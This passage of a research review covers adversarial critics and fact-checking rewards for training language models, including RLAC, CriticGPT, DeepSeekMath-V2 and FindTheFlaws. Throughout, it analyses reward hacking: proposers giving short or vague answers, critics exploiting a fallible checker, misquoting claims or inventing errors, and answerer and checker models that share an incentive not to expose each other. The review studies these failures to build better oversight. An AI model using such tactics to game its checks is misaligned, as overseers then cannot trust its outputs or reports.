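Some of the measured error comes from flaws in the tests. Seo and colleagues found 344 examples, out of 1,749, in which a model disagreed with the human label but gave reasoning that other models judged sound. On inspection, 117 had the wrong label, 159 were ambiguous, and the model was wrong in only 68. Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 76 to 86 out of 100. Checkers are therefore probably better than the raw scores suggest, at least on clear claims.

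Checkers still disagree badly. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) ran two checkers on the same 2,000 claims from Reddit's AI search tool. One found 28.8% of the claims unsupported and the other 11.0%, but only 8.7% were found unsupported by both. A critic trained against the first checker could get more than twice as many accusations confirmed as one trained against the second, even if both criticised the same text.

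### Contradictions in the proposer's own answers

Where no source covers a claim, a critic can still question the proposer. *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) has one model cross-examine another. The examiner asks about the claim and its implications, follows up if needed, and then decides whether the claim is correct. In one example, a model claims that Hera is the Greek god of marriage, but answers "Hymenaeus" when the examiner asks who the Greek god of marriage is.

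Cohen and colleagues tested this on four sets of factual questions. On one of them, PopQA, ChatGPT played both roles, and the majority result of three examinations decided whether a claim was rejected. The examiner caught 84% of the false claims, and 87% of the claims it rejected were false. Asking ChatGPT whether it was sure caught only 36% of the false claims.

The examiner's precision was high partly because more than half of ChatGPT's answers were wrong. The examiner rejected about 15% of correct claims, so its precision would be only about 23% on a text where 5% of the claims are false (own calculation).

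Cross-examination also can't catch a false story that is consistent. A biography could date Curie's chemistry prize to 1921, give her age at the time as 54, and put the prize 18 years after her first. These statements agree with each other, but all three are wrong. If training rewarded only consistency, the proposer could get full reward for telling this story every time. Cohen and colleagues found a model that claimed an octahedron has eight vertices (it has six) and repeated the mistake when questioned. In the 96 examinations they read, the questioned model gave false answers in about 80% of those where the examiner accepted a false claim, and in 45% of those where the examiner rejected a correct one.

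### Using checks as a training reward

Two recent methods reward a proposer directly from checks against documents, without a critic.

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) give an answer a reward of 1 if a checker finds no contradiction between it and the retrieved documents, and 0 if it finds any. They search the web in advance for each training question, using a reference answer as the query, and keep up to ten pages. During training, a program picks the most relevant passages and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, compares them with the whole answer. This made training two to four times faster than splitting the answer into claims and checking each one.

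After Qwen3-8B was trained on ordinary user requests, the share of claims in its biographies that evidence didn't support fell from 76.2% to 45.8%. The model wrote far fewer claims per biography (13.6 instead of 30.0) but almost as many correct ones (8.6 instead of 8.8). On PopQA, wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% of all responses, largely because the model declined to answer 55.2% of the questions.

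Chen and colleagues compared this with a reward based on VeriScore, a successor to FActScore. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) gives its formula, which combines the share of claims that evidence supports with the number of supported claims, up to a target. This reward cut unsupported claims in biographies to 51.7%, but it lowered the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 54.7 to 42.2. The model had learned to write true but vague or irrelevant statements. With the all-or-nothing reward, the AlpacaEval score barely changed, at 53.9.

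A model can also exploit the all-or-nothing reward by writing very short answers, which contain little to contradict. Chen and colleagues penalise the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, and when they set this penalty too low, the model wrote brief, uninformative answers. The reward also does not penalise unsupported claims unless a document contradicts them. The biography results are encouraging on this point because that test did count unsupported claims as errors. But Chen and colleagues discarded training questions for which they found fewer than three documents, so they never tried the reward where evidence is scarcest.

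*MARCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, that a checker that sees the proposer's answer may simply agree with it. One model answers a question from a set of documents, then turns its answer into smaller questions. The same model, now acting as the checker, answers these from the documents without seeing the original answer. If this system wrote the Curie biography, the checker would be asked "When did Marie Curie win the Nobel Prize in Chemistry?" without knowing that the biography says 1921. The reward is 0 if all the checker's answers match the original and −1 if any differ. Li and colleagues concentrate on numbers, which are easy to compare.

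They trained Llama 3.1 8B on general questions that require combining facts from several documents. On two tests of faithfulness to source documents, its average share of consistent answers rose from 55.2% to 75.2%. A version trained on biomedical questions rose from 57.1% to 85.2% on a third test. The all-or-nothing rule also beat a penalty proportional to the share of wrong claims, scoring 61.3% against 55.5% across all the tests in that comparison. The model wrote fewer questions per answer as training went on, which makes a mismatch less likely. Telling it to write at least three mostly stopped the decline.

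The checker isn't independent even when it can't see the answer, because the same model acts as both answerer and checker and can misread a document the same way in each role. Both roles also get a higher reward when their answers match, so neither gains by exposing the other's mistakes, unlike a critic that is rewarded for confirmed errors.

### Claims that no source settles

Some accusations have no clear verdict even with good evidence. One reference book may call Marie Curie Polish and another French, and both descriptions are defensible, since she was born in Warsaw and became a French citizen. In Seo and colleagues' 159 ambiguous examples, the most common problem was incomplete or indirect information in the document (38%), followed by vague wording (30%), background knowledge that the document left out (20%) and numerical precision (10%), such as a claim that gives 1,000 where the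 document gives 1,000.3.

A claim about recent events, such as who holds an office, can be true when the proposer writes it and false when the checker looks it up. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives its fact-checkers the date of each answer and has them judge it by the information available then. They mark a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicts it, and otherwise mark it true, even when the evidence is ambiguous or sources legitimately disagree.

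That rule protects the proposer, but it would penalise a critic for any accusation about a disputed claim. The critic would learn not to challenge such claims, and the proposer could present one side of a dispute as settled. A separate "uncertain" verdict with no reward or penalty is fairer to the critic. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) used one when checking the answer keys of cybersecurity tests. It flagged an answer when at least half the models agreed on a different one, then checked about 1,000 of these flags against sources. The checker confirmed 23.8% of them, rejected 65.4% and left 9.1% uncertain.

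A critic could also change the accusation into a claim about what the sources contain. "Curie was not French" has no clear verdict, but the checker can confirm that "the text calls Curie simply French, although standard sources also call her Polish" by finding two sources that differ.

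## Does training a writer against a fact-checked critic reduce errors?

In the biography experiment in *RLAC*, training against a fact-checked critic cut the number of wrong facts in the average eight-sentence biography from about 12 to 3, while the number of correct facts rose slightly. Most of that improvement probably came from the checking rather than from the critic, because a method that looked up every fact did almost as well. The critic mainly saved work, bringing the writer to the same accuracy with less than a fifth as many checks.

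### Why one accusation can stand in for a full check

Wu and colleagues start from a strict goal, which is that every claim in a text should be correct. Let $R(c)$ be 1 if claim $c$ is correct and 0 if it is false. Multiplying these numbers together gives 1 if the whole text is correct and 0 if even one claim is false. Taking the smallest of them gives exactly the same result:

$$\prod_{c} R(c)=\min_{c} R(c).$$

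In the short biography of Marie Curie, the years of her life and the date of her physics prize each score 1, and the wrong date for her chemistry prize scores 0. The product and the minimum of these scores are both 0. Checking the worst claim is therefore enough to tell whether a text is flawless. The critic has the hard job of finding that claim without checking all the others.

The result is a game. The critic picks the claim it thinks most likely to fail, and the proposer tries to write texts in which even that claim passes:

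$$\max_{\text{proposer}}\;\min_{\text{critic}}\;\mathbb{E}\,[R(c)]$$

Here $c$ is the claim the critic picks, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the proposer's texts and the critic's choices. If the critic finds a false claim whenever there is one, the best proposer in this game is also best under the original goal. A real critic misses some errors, so the proposer's average reward is higher than its share of flawless texts.

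A perfect critic would give the proposer little to learn from at the start of training. If errors occurred independently, fewer than one in a million of the untrained Qwen3-8B's biographies would be flawless (own calculation). A perfect critic would therefore find an error in nearly every draft, and the proposer would get zero reward whether a draft had 6 errors or 12. A critic that picked one of 34 facts at random would find an error about 18% of the time in the 6-error draft and 35% in the 12-error draft, so training could still favour the better draft.

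### How both models learn from the checks

In each round, the proposer writes ten biographies of the same person and the critic accuses a claim in each. A confirmed accusation earns the critic 1 and the proposer 0, and a rejected one reverses these rewards. Training then pairs a biography that survived, $y^+$, with one that didn't, $y^-$, and adjusts the proposer to reduce the DPO loss:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right)$$

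Here, $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the proposer writes $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the same probability for a reference copy of the model. $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the proposer close to the reference copy. The loss falls when the surviving biography becomes more likely relative to the other one.

The critic learns the same way, from pairs of confirmed and rejected accusations. If a biography has no errors and the checker is accurate, the checker rejects every accusation, so there are no pairs for the critic to learn from.

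If the checker is accurate, a false accusation does not reduce the proposer's reward, but it can let a real error go unpunished. Suppose the critic challenges the correct 1903 date in the Curie biography and misses the wrong date for the chemistry prize. The checker rejects the accusation and the proposer gets its full reward. The biography then counts as having survived the critic, so training may make the proposer more likely to produce it, error included.

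The share of the 8B model's facts that were correct dipped from 65.3% to 64.1% before it began to climb. Wu and colleagues are probably right to attribute the dip to the untrained critic, whose accusations were often trivial or wrong.

### Fewer errors, or just fewer facts?

A proposer can improve its accuracy by saying less, so the number of correct facts matters as much as the number of wrong ones. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on biographies of 120 people and tested them on 50 others. They compared their method with two alternatives. FactTune-FS, from 2024, checks every fact in every training biography. ArmoRM is a reward model, which reads a text and predicts a quality score without looking anything up. For eight-sentence biographies, the results were:

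| Model and training | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct | Checks used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | – |
| 8B, ArmoRM | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | – |
| 8B, FactTune-FS | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| 8B, RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |
| 4B, untrained | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% | – |
| 4B, ArmoRM | 21.0 | 10.0 | 67.7% | – |
| 4B, FactTune-FS | 20.7 | 6.0 | 77.5% | 341,657 |
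| 4B, RLAC | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% | 48,000 |

The 8B RLAC model gave three quarters fewer wrong facts than the untrained 8B model and about two more correct ones, so the RLAC models didn't reduce errors just by giving fewer facts.

RLAC's lead over exhaustive checking is less clear. The 8B model trained with RLAC made 0.8 fewer errors per biography than the one trained with FactTune-FS, but it also stated 0.8 fewer correct facts, so part of its higher percentage of correct facts came from saying less. The 4B model trained with RLAC did better than its FactTune-FS counterpart on both counts. If each of the 50 test subjects had one biography, the 8B model's lead is about 40 fewer wrong facts out of some 1,400 (own calculation), which could partly be luck, but the version of *RLAC* published in 2026 reports that the results held across random seeds.

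The saving in checks is much larger. The 8B model needed about 67,000 checks to reach 84% accuracy with RLAC and about 368,000 with FactTune-FS. The saving should grow with text length, because exhaustive checking must cover every new fact while the critic still makes four accusations. For the 8B model, FactTune-FS used 4.4 times as many checks as RLAC on four-sentence biographies and 5.7 times as many on eight-sentence ones. These figures leave out the resources used to run and train the critic, so the saving matters most when each check is resource-intensive.

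ArmoRM rewards a writer without checking its facts. After training with it, the 4B model put about 40% more facts into four-sentence biographies, but the share that were correct rose only from 61.0% to 62.6%. The 8B model's accuracy on the same task fell from 69.6% to 65.4%.

Even the best model still falls far short of the goal in the derivation. It gets about 3 of 27 facts wrong, so only around 4% of its biographies would contain no errors if errors occurred independently (own calculation).

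### Does the critic need training too?

To find out, Wu and colleagues trained the 4B proposer against a critic that never changed. They also tried replacing the checker's verdicts with random ones:

| Training of the 4B model | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |
| Fixed critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
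| Trained critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

The fixed critic produced the highest accuracy in the table, but the proposer achieved this by stating fewer facts. Wu and colleagues conclude that the trained critic is better because it reduced errors while the number of correct facts rose. Which critic is better depends on what the text is for. Compared with the fixed critic, the trained one led to 3.8 more correct facts and 1.1 more wrong ones per biography. The fixed critic is therefore preferable if one wrong fact does more harm than about 3.6 correct facts do good (own calculation).

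The fixed critic did lose its ability to find errors. Late in training, the checker rejected about 81% of its accusations, compared with about 60% of the trained critic's. So about 19% of the fixed critic's accusations were right, while about 17.5% of the facts in the 4B model's test biographies were wrong. If both figures describe the same model, the fixed critic did little better than picking facts at random. The proposer had apparently learned to avoid the kinds of error this critic could spot.

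The test with random verdicts confirms that the proposer learns from the checker and not just from extra practice. Because random verdicts are an extreme case, the test doesn't show how well the method would work with a checker that is wrong 10% or 20% of the time.

### The same method on code

In the coding experiments, the critic reads a program and proposes an input it expects to make the program fail. The checker runs the program and a reference solution on that input and compares the outputs. The critic doesn't have to know the right output, and *RLAC* hides the reference solution from both the writer and the critic.

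Training with RLAC raised a 7B coding model's average across nine benchmark scores from 50.8 to 53.2. A method that ran a full set of existing tests on every program raised it to 52.3. For a version of the model already trained to follow instructions, RLAC raised the average from 55.1 to 56.6, and the other method raised it to 55.9. RLAC used 2,000 training problems and ran 192,000 tests, while the other method used about 22,000 problems and ran 7.86 million tests. But *RLAC* acknowledges that running tests takes little compute. The better argument for using a critic in programming is that nobody can list every input that might break a program.

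A fixed critic became less effective here as well. The share of its tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. Training the critic had only a small effect on the programs. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the proposer scored 93.3% with the trained critic and 92.1% with the fixed one, a difference of two problems.

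### How far the biography result can be trusted

FActScore was used both to check claims during training and to measure success afterwards. If the proposer learned to write claims that FActScore wrongly accepts, its test score would rise along with its training reward. FactTune-FS had the same advantage, so the comparison between the two methods is reasonably fair, but the improvement over the untrained models may look bigger than it is. A lead of 2.2 percentage points also means little because scores depend heavily on the evidence source and the grading model, as Amatya and colleagues found.

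Wikipedia was also the only source, and the people came from a dataset of Wikipedia biographies. This avoids the hardest cases, where Wikipedia has almost nothing about the subject. But FActScore treats unsupported claims as errors, so the proposer may have learned partly to stick to what Wikipedia covers. That would make its biographies easier to verify, but it wouldn't mean the proposer knew more or made fewer mistakes.

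The largest model in these experiments had eight billion parameters, and about a third of its facts were wrong to begin with, so the critic had many errors to find. A stronger proposer makes fewer errors, and they are probably harder to spot, so a critic working from memory might add much less. The biography critic relied on its own knowledge and could not search for evidence before making an accusation.

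The critic also has to accuse a claim even when all of them are correct, so the size of any penalty makes no difference. This is harmless to the proposer if the checker is perfect, because the accusation fails. But if the checker is fallible, the critic can look for correct claims that the checker is likely to misjudge. Suppose the checker wrongly rejects 11% of correct claims, as two of the models in GauntletScore did in tests, and a flawless biography contains 24 claims. If the mistakes are independent, there is a 94% chance that the checker would reject at least one of the claims (own calculation). A critic that picked a claim at random would beat this biography only 11% of the time, but one that had learned exactly which claims the checker gets wrong could beat it 94% of the time.

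### Accusing claims that nobody made

A critic can also earn a reward by misquoting the writer. Suppose the biography says that Curie shared the physics prize in 1903, and the critic accuses it of saying that she won the prize alone. An encyclopaedia would show that this claim is false, so the critic would be rewarded without finding an error. To prevent this, *RLAC* makes the critic cite a sentence and checks whether the claim follows from it before fact-checking the claim.

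Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence*, reworked this step when they adapted RLAC to questions about people's feelings and intentions. Their critic must quote the exact words it objects to and restate the claim in at most 20 words. If the wording doesn't match exactly, a model decides whether the claim is a direct paraphrase of the quote. That model doesn't see the video and is instructed not to judge whether the claim is true.

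The copied words identify the accusation more precisely than a sentence number does, but they create a new loophole. If a biography said "Some accounts wrongly state that Curie won the chemistry prize in 1921", a critic could copy only "Curie won the chemistry prize in 1921". The paraphrase model receives only the copied words and the restated claim, so it would accept the accusation. The original test would probably catch this because it uses the whole sentence. Ong and colleagues didn't run their adaptation without this step, so their results don't show how much difference it makes.

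They also had no encyclopaedia to check against. Their checker was a frozen copy of the untrained model, Qwen3.5-9B, which received the video clip or conversation and the accused claim, but not the rest of the proposer's answer. It wasn't told that a critic had chosen the claim, since knowing this might have made it more likely to reject the claim. The verdict determined 80% of the reward and correct formatting the other 20%.

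Ong and colleagues built this version as a point of comparison for their own method, RLCE. For each pair of possible answers, RLCE writes tests of what the evidence should show if one is right and the other is wrong. To decide whether "Nice job" is praise or sarcasm, for example, it might test whether the speaker's tone matches the words. They also tried simply asking the frozen model whether each answer was correct. The table gives average scores out of 100 over three training runs:

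| Task | Untrained | Asking the frozen model | RLAC adaptation | RLCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why someone in a video did something (IntentQA) | 55.3 | 57.3 | 56.8 | 58.5 |
| Whether a speaker's sentiment is positive or negative (MOSEI) | 64.9 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 70.9 |
| Whether a clip contains a punchline (UR-FUNNY) | 63.1 | 60.4 | 62.0 | 69.5 |
| Following preferences a user gave earlier (PrefEval) | 44.7 | 46.7 | 55.3 | 75.4 |

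The adaptation improved on the untrained model in three tasks and did slightly worse in the fourth, where a drop of about one point on 224 clips is two or three answers. It scored lower than RLCE on all four. Compared with simply asking the frozen model, the critic made a clear difference only on PrefEval. That task is the closest to checking a fact against a source, because the user's preference is usually in the conversation. But two methods that graded answers against written criteria, without a trained critic, also scored about 56 on PrefEval, so the gain there doesn't depend on a trained critic.

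The three video tasks suit this kind of critic less well. The checker had to answer "no" whether the clip contradicted a claim or just didn't support it, so the critic could win by attacking any reasonable interpretation that the clip didn't clearly confirm. It could also attack a detail in the proposer's explanation, although the final test scored only the answer. A proposer that correctly recognised a joke could therefore lose reward for describing the speaker's expression badly.

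These results may also understate what RLAC can do on such tasks. To save computing time, Ong and colleagues trained the critic on only one response per clip, whereas the original method trains it on every response.

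## How can critics be kept from inventing errors?

In *RLAC*, a checker tested the biography critic's claims, so an invented error usually earned the critic nothing. Critics of summaries, programs and mathematical proofs often work without such a check, and they have reported nonexistent errors ever since researchers first trained them.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to imitate human-written critiques of short summaries. They then asked people to list the faults in a summary, either alone or with eight model-written critiques. People who had the critiques listed about 50% more faults and took only slightly longer.

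Some of those extra faults could have been imaginary. To find out, Saunders and colleagues had some writers hide a flaw in a summary and later judge other people's critiques of it. People found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it. The writers judged about the same share of critiques valid with help (71%) as without it (73%). But people wrote more critiques with help, so the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary (own calculation).

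Saunders and colleagues' model had to write a critique even if the summary was perfect. They also had it estimate the probability that each critique was valid and helpful, and they showed people the highest-rated critiques first. This rating was an early form of second check, but people still decided which critiques to use.

OpenAI applied the idea to computer programs two years later. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe CriticGPT, a critic whose reward imitated human ratings of its critiques. People struggle to rate a critique if they don't know what is wrong with the program, so contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, described each bug, and then compared several critiques of the altered program. Critics trained without these altered programs did much worse.

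CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors did, although the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. It also reported far more nonexistent bugs and trivial complaints than they did. Training had helped, since untrained ChatGPT invented even more. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's in 63% of cases, according to OpenAI's announcement. (The paper's abstract gives the same figure for a comparison with human critiques.)

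### Finding more bugs or inventing fewer

A critique with more comments is more likely to mention the real bug, but also to invent one. McAleese and colleagues built a search procedure that let them choose the balance between catching real bugs and inventing false ones without retraining the critic.

Each of CriticGPT's comments begins by quoting a passage of the program. The search makes the model start a quotation, which forces it to find something to criticise. It samples four possible continuations, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and forces another comment onto each. After four rounds it has 28 critiques, and it picks the one with the highest value of

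$$\text{reward model's score}+\lambda\times\text{number of quoted passages}.$$

Each comment adds $\lambda$ to a critique's score. Suppose one critique has two comments and a score of 1.0 before this addition, and another has five comments and a score of 0.4. The short critique ranks higher if $\lambda$ is 0.1 (1.2 to 0.9), but the long one ranks higher if $\lambda$ is 0.3 (1.9 to 1.6). The settings that McAleese and colleagues tried gave averages of two to five comments. Longer critiques missed fewer serious problems but contained more spurious ones.

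The search can avoid an invented bug only if the reward model gives it a low score. McAleese and colleagues also don't know which setting produces the best training data, because finding out would mean collecting separate data and training a separate model for each setting.

Contractors who received CriticGPT's critique as a draft often deleted its comments and less often added their own. Their final critiques were more thorough than those of contractors working alone, and contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's. At the same level of thoroughness, these critiques also contained fewer spurious claims than CriticGPT's did at any search setting. However, training needs many thousands of rewards, and a person can't filter the critique behind each one.

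### Why a right verdict isn't enough

Rewarding a critic only for its overall verdict can still encourage false accusations. Suppose the critic has to say whether the short biography of Marie Curie contains an error. It says yes and blames the 1903 date for her physics prize, which is correct. The biography does give the wrong year for her chemistry prize, so the critic's verdict is right and it gets its full reward, and training makes the false accusation more likely.

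Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, identified this flaw when training a critic of mathematical proofs. The critic lists the problems in a proof and gives it a score of 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. The original reward compared the critic's score $s'$ with an expert's score $s$:

$$R_{\text{score}}=1-|s'-s|.$$

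A critic loses reward if it invents an error in a correct proof and lowers the score, but on a flawed proof it can get full reward for the right score even if all the errors it reports are imaginary.

Their solution, meta-verification, uses a second model to check whether the reported problems exist and justify the score. Mathematicians first rated a set of the critic's reports, and the second model learned to predict their ratings. The critic's reward then became

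$$R_V=R_{\text{format}}\cdot R_{\text{score}}\cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the report follows the required layout and 0 otherwise, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the second model's rating. The rating is 0 if all the reported problems are invalid and 0.5 if only some are. If they are all valid, or the critic reports none, the rating is 1, falling to 0.5 if the report is badly worded or its score doesn't fit its findings.

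The table shows what different reports would earn on a proof that the expert scored 0, assuming that the second model applies these rules correctly (own calculation):

| Critic's report | Reward for the score alone | Reward with meta-verification |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0, real flaw named | 1 | 1 |
| Score 0, one real flaw and one invented | 1 | 0.5 |
| Score 0, only invented flaws | 1 | 0 |
| Score 0, no flaw named | 1 | 0.5 |
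| Score 1, no flaw named | 0 | 0 |

The second model doesn't penalise missed errors. It would give the report in the last row a rating of 1, and the reward is 0 only because the critic's score is wrong. This keeps the second model's task simple, since it only has to test the reported problems, not search for others.

The rules also discourage the critic from guessing when it can't find the flaw. If it is certain that a proof fails but can't locate the flaw, it can give the proof a score of 0, name no flaw and receive a reward of 0.5. Naming one suspected flaw earns 1 if the flaw is real and 0 if it isn't, so the critic should name it only if it is more than 50% likely to be real (own calculation).

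Meta-verification raised the average rating of the critic's reports from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held out from training, while the critic's scores stayed as accurate as before. The reasons seem to have improved without any change in the verdicts. But the ratings came from the same second model that had supplied the reward, so the critic may have learned partly to write reports that this model rates highly. Independent expert ratings would have been stronger evidence.

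### Using many critics to label new proofs

Shao and colleagues also used the second model to produce training data. The critic analyses each new proof many times, and the second model checks every reported problem several times. A report counts if most of these checks confirm it. The proof receives the lowest score given in any report if enough confirmed reports gave that score. If no report is confirmed, the proof is labelled correct. Unclear cases go to experts or are discarded.

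Repeated criticism needs this filter because more attempts produce more false accusations as well as finding more real flaws. Suppose a critic spots a subtle flaw only 10% of the time and invents a flaw in a correct proof 2% of the time. If its attempts are independent, 64 of them have a more than 99% chance of finding the subtle flaw, but they will also produce at least one invented flaw in 73% of correct proofs. A filter that rejects 95% of the inventions would reduce the share of correct proofs falsely accused to about 6% (own calculation). In practice the attempts aren't independent, because the same model makes all of them and may repeat the same mistake.

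This procedure completely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say its labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but they give no figure.

The proposer also had to criticise its own proofs. Before this training, it tended to call them correct even when the separate critic easily found flaws. The proof's score made up 76% of the new reward and the quality of the self-criticism 24%. A proposer with a worthless proof therefore earned up to 0.24 for describing its flaws accurately and nothing for claiming it was correct. It would lose the same 0.24 for inventing a flaw in a correct proof.

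The finished system, which repeatedly wrote and criticised proofs, solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. Experts graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the second model's assessments. They show that the whole system works, but not how much meta-verification contributed, because Shao and colleagues didn't train a version without it.

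### Two other ways to reward a critic

Juneja and colleagues avoid invented explanations by not asking their critic to explain its labels. The critic gains or loses a point for each step of a mathematical solution that it labels, so it can't earn a reward by rejecting a whole solution for a false reason.

The proposer in this scheme takes a correct step and tries to corrupt it without the critic noticing. It gains a point if the critic accepts the corrupted step, gets nothing if the critic catches it, and loses a point if the step is still correct. Half the steps used to train the critic are untouched, so a critic that flagged everything would earn zero on average. On steps labelled by people, the trained critic had higher precision and recall than the alternatives it was compared with.

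Juneja and colleagues report that using the critic to guide other models through mathematics problems improved their accuracy by an average of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest trained alternative, but the benchmark scores they list give an average gain of about 2.3 points (own calculation). During training, a program classifies each step as correct or incorrect by comparing its wording, numbers and order of operations with a reference solution. The program might therefore mark an unusual but valid step as wrong and train the critic to make the same false accusation.

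*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) looks at what happens after the criticism in writing tasks, which have no reference solution. The proposer writes a draft, the critic comments, and the proposer revises. A larger model then reads everything and scores the critic from 1 to 10, based on whether the comment identifies a real weakness, whether the proposer followed it, and whether that part of the text improved.

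Each condition prevents a failure that the others would allow. If the critic were rewarded whenever the revision was better, it could invent a weakness and still be rewarded for an unrelated improvement. If it were rewarded for comments that merely sounded sensible, it would have no incentive to write ones the proposer could use. However, the score is a graded overall judgement, so a comment that fails one condition can still earn some reward.

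Kim and colleagues tested several kinds of feedback on the same drafts, which scored 72.33 out of 100 on a writing benchmark before revision:

| Feedback given to the proposer | Score after revision |
|---|---|
| None | 73.30 |
| Generic advice | 73.34 |
| A comment written about a different draft | 72.88 |
| Comment from a much larger, untrained critic | 73.82 |
| Comment from a critic rewarded for the comment's quality | 74.23 |
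| Comment from a critic rewarded for a better revision | 74.44 |
| Comment from a critic rewarded on all three conditions | 75.11 |

The comments about a different draft are a rough stand-in for invented criticism, since they mostly describe weaknesses the text doesn't have. They led to slightly worse revisions than no comment. These scores measure the revised texts, so they are only indirect evidence of how often each critic invented a weakness.

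A well-written comment could also persuade the larger model that scores the critic. A second judge from another company, Claude Opus 4.8, chose the same best comment for 89.5% of prompts, so the choices are less likely to reflect a quirk of one model, but the two models could still share a weakness.

### A critic that people will keep using

False alarms cause a different problem once a critic leaves the laboratory, because people stop reading it. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe the code reviewer that OpenAI uses on its own software and offers to customers. They deliberately let it miss somewhat more bugs so that it would raise fewer false alarms. They want each comment to have a high value of

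$$P(\text{correct})\times S-V-P(\text{incorrect})\times F$$

where $S$ is the cost that a correct comment saves, $V$ is the cost of checking it, and $F$ is the harm a false alarm does. A comment is worth making if the probability that it is correct exceeds $(V+F)/(S+F)$ (own derivation). This has the same form as the threshold that Agarwal and colleagues derived for a critic that pays a fee for every accusation.

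Suppose checking a comment takes five minutes and a false alarm does as much harm as losing another ten. A bug that would waste an hour is worth reporting if the reviewer is at least 21% confident, and one that would waste 20 minutes is worth reporting at 50% or above. A typing error that would waste four minutes isn't worth reporting even if the reviewer is certain. The formula therefore excludes trivial complaints as well as doubtful ones.

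A critic can also reduce false alarms without missing more bugs if it can investigate before it comments. When GPT-5 saw only the lines that had changed, it found many important problems but raised many false alarms. When it could also read the rest of the software and run code, it found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Special training improved it further. More time to think also helped, mainly by reducing false alarms.

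Programmers change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This rate can differ from the reviewer's precision, because a programmer might ignore a correct comment or act on a false one. The rate is lower for code that OpenAI's Codex wrote without human help (46%) than for code by people (53%). Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer about equally effective on both kinds of code, although the same underlying model writes and reviews the Codex code and so might overlook its own mistakes.

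They don't recommend using the same reviewer to train models. They think a reviewer that supplies a training reward should catch as many errors as possible, even if it raises more false alarms. It can also see extra information about the task, so it has to guess less about what the programmer intended. But they warn that a model optimised too strongly for such a reviewer's approval may become overly cautious.

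### Testing a critic on correct answers

A test that contains only flawed answers can't show how often a critic attacks correct ones, because a critic that condemned every answer would get every verdict right. Both of CriticGPT's main tests used only programs with known bugs, so the bugs it invented there appeared alongside real ones. The closest thing to a test on correct answers used ChatGPT training examples that one person had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem in one of these, people who reviewed the answer with its critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the rating. The other 76% presumably included both trivial complaints and false alarms.

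*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains correct and flawed answers in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other subjects. Experts described the error in most of the flawed ones. A critic has to judge each answer and identify the error if there is one, so the test can detect both false accusations and right verdicts given for the wrong reasons.

On difficult science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the error. A developer who looked only at the verdicts would have thought the three models were equally good critics.

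A critic's precision depends on the share of flawed answers among those it checks. The science set has 191 correct solutions and 191 flawed ones, so precision will look much better there than on text with few errors. A developer should therefore measure how often the critic flags flawed answers and how often it flags correct ones, then calculate precision for the mix the critic will face in use.

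### Who checks the second model?

Meta-verification relies on the assumption that checking a reported error is easier than finding one, which is often true. If a critic reports that line 12 of a proof divides by zero, a reader only has to check line 12. But the second model in DeepSeekMath-V2 judges the critic's whole report, so the critic could learn to persuade it with spurious criticism.

One of Recchia and colleagues' tests closely resembles the second model's job. Test-takers see arguments that reach the right verdict about a program but don't correctly identify the real errors, and must explain what is wrong with each argument. The best model's answers matched the expert explanation only 40% of the time, and those of the human experts who took the test matched it 26% of the time. The experts' low agreement suggests that some of these cases are ambiguous, and newer models may do better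 than the ones tested, which date from 2025 or earlier. The result is still a warning, because meta-verification is supposed to catch right verdicts with wrong reasons.

The second model may also share the critic's blind spots. In DeepSeekMath-V2, one model learned both to criticise proofs and to check those criticisms. If it wrongly treats an extra condition as necessary for a theorem, it could accuse a correct proof of omitting that condition and then confirm its own accusation. An error that the critic misses every time never reaches the second model, so the automatic procedure labels the flawed proof as correct and trains the next critic on that label.

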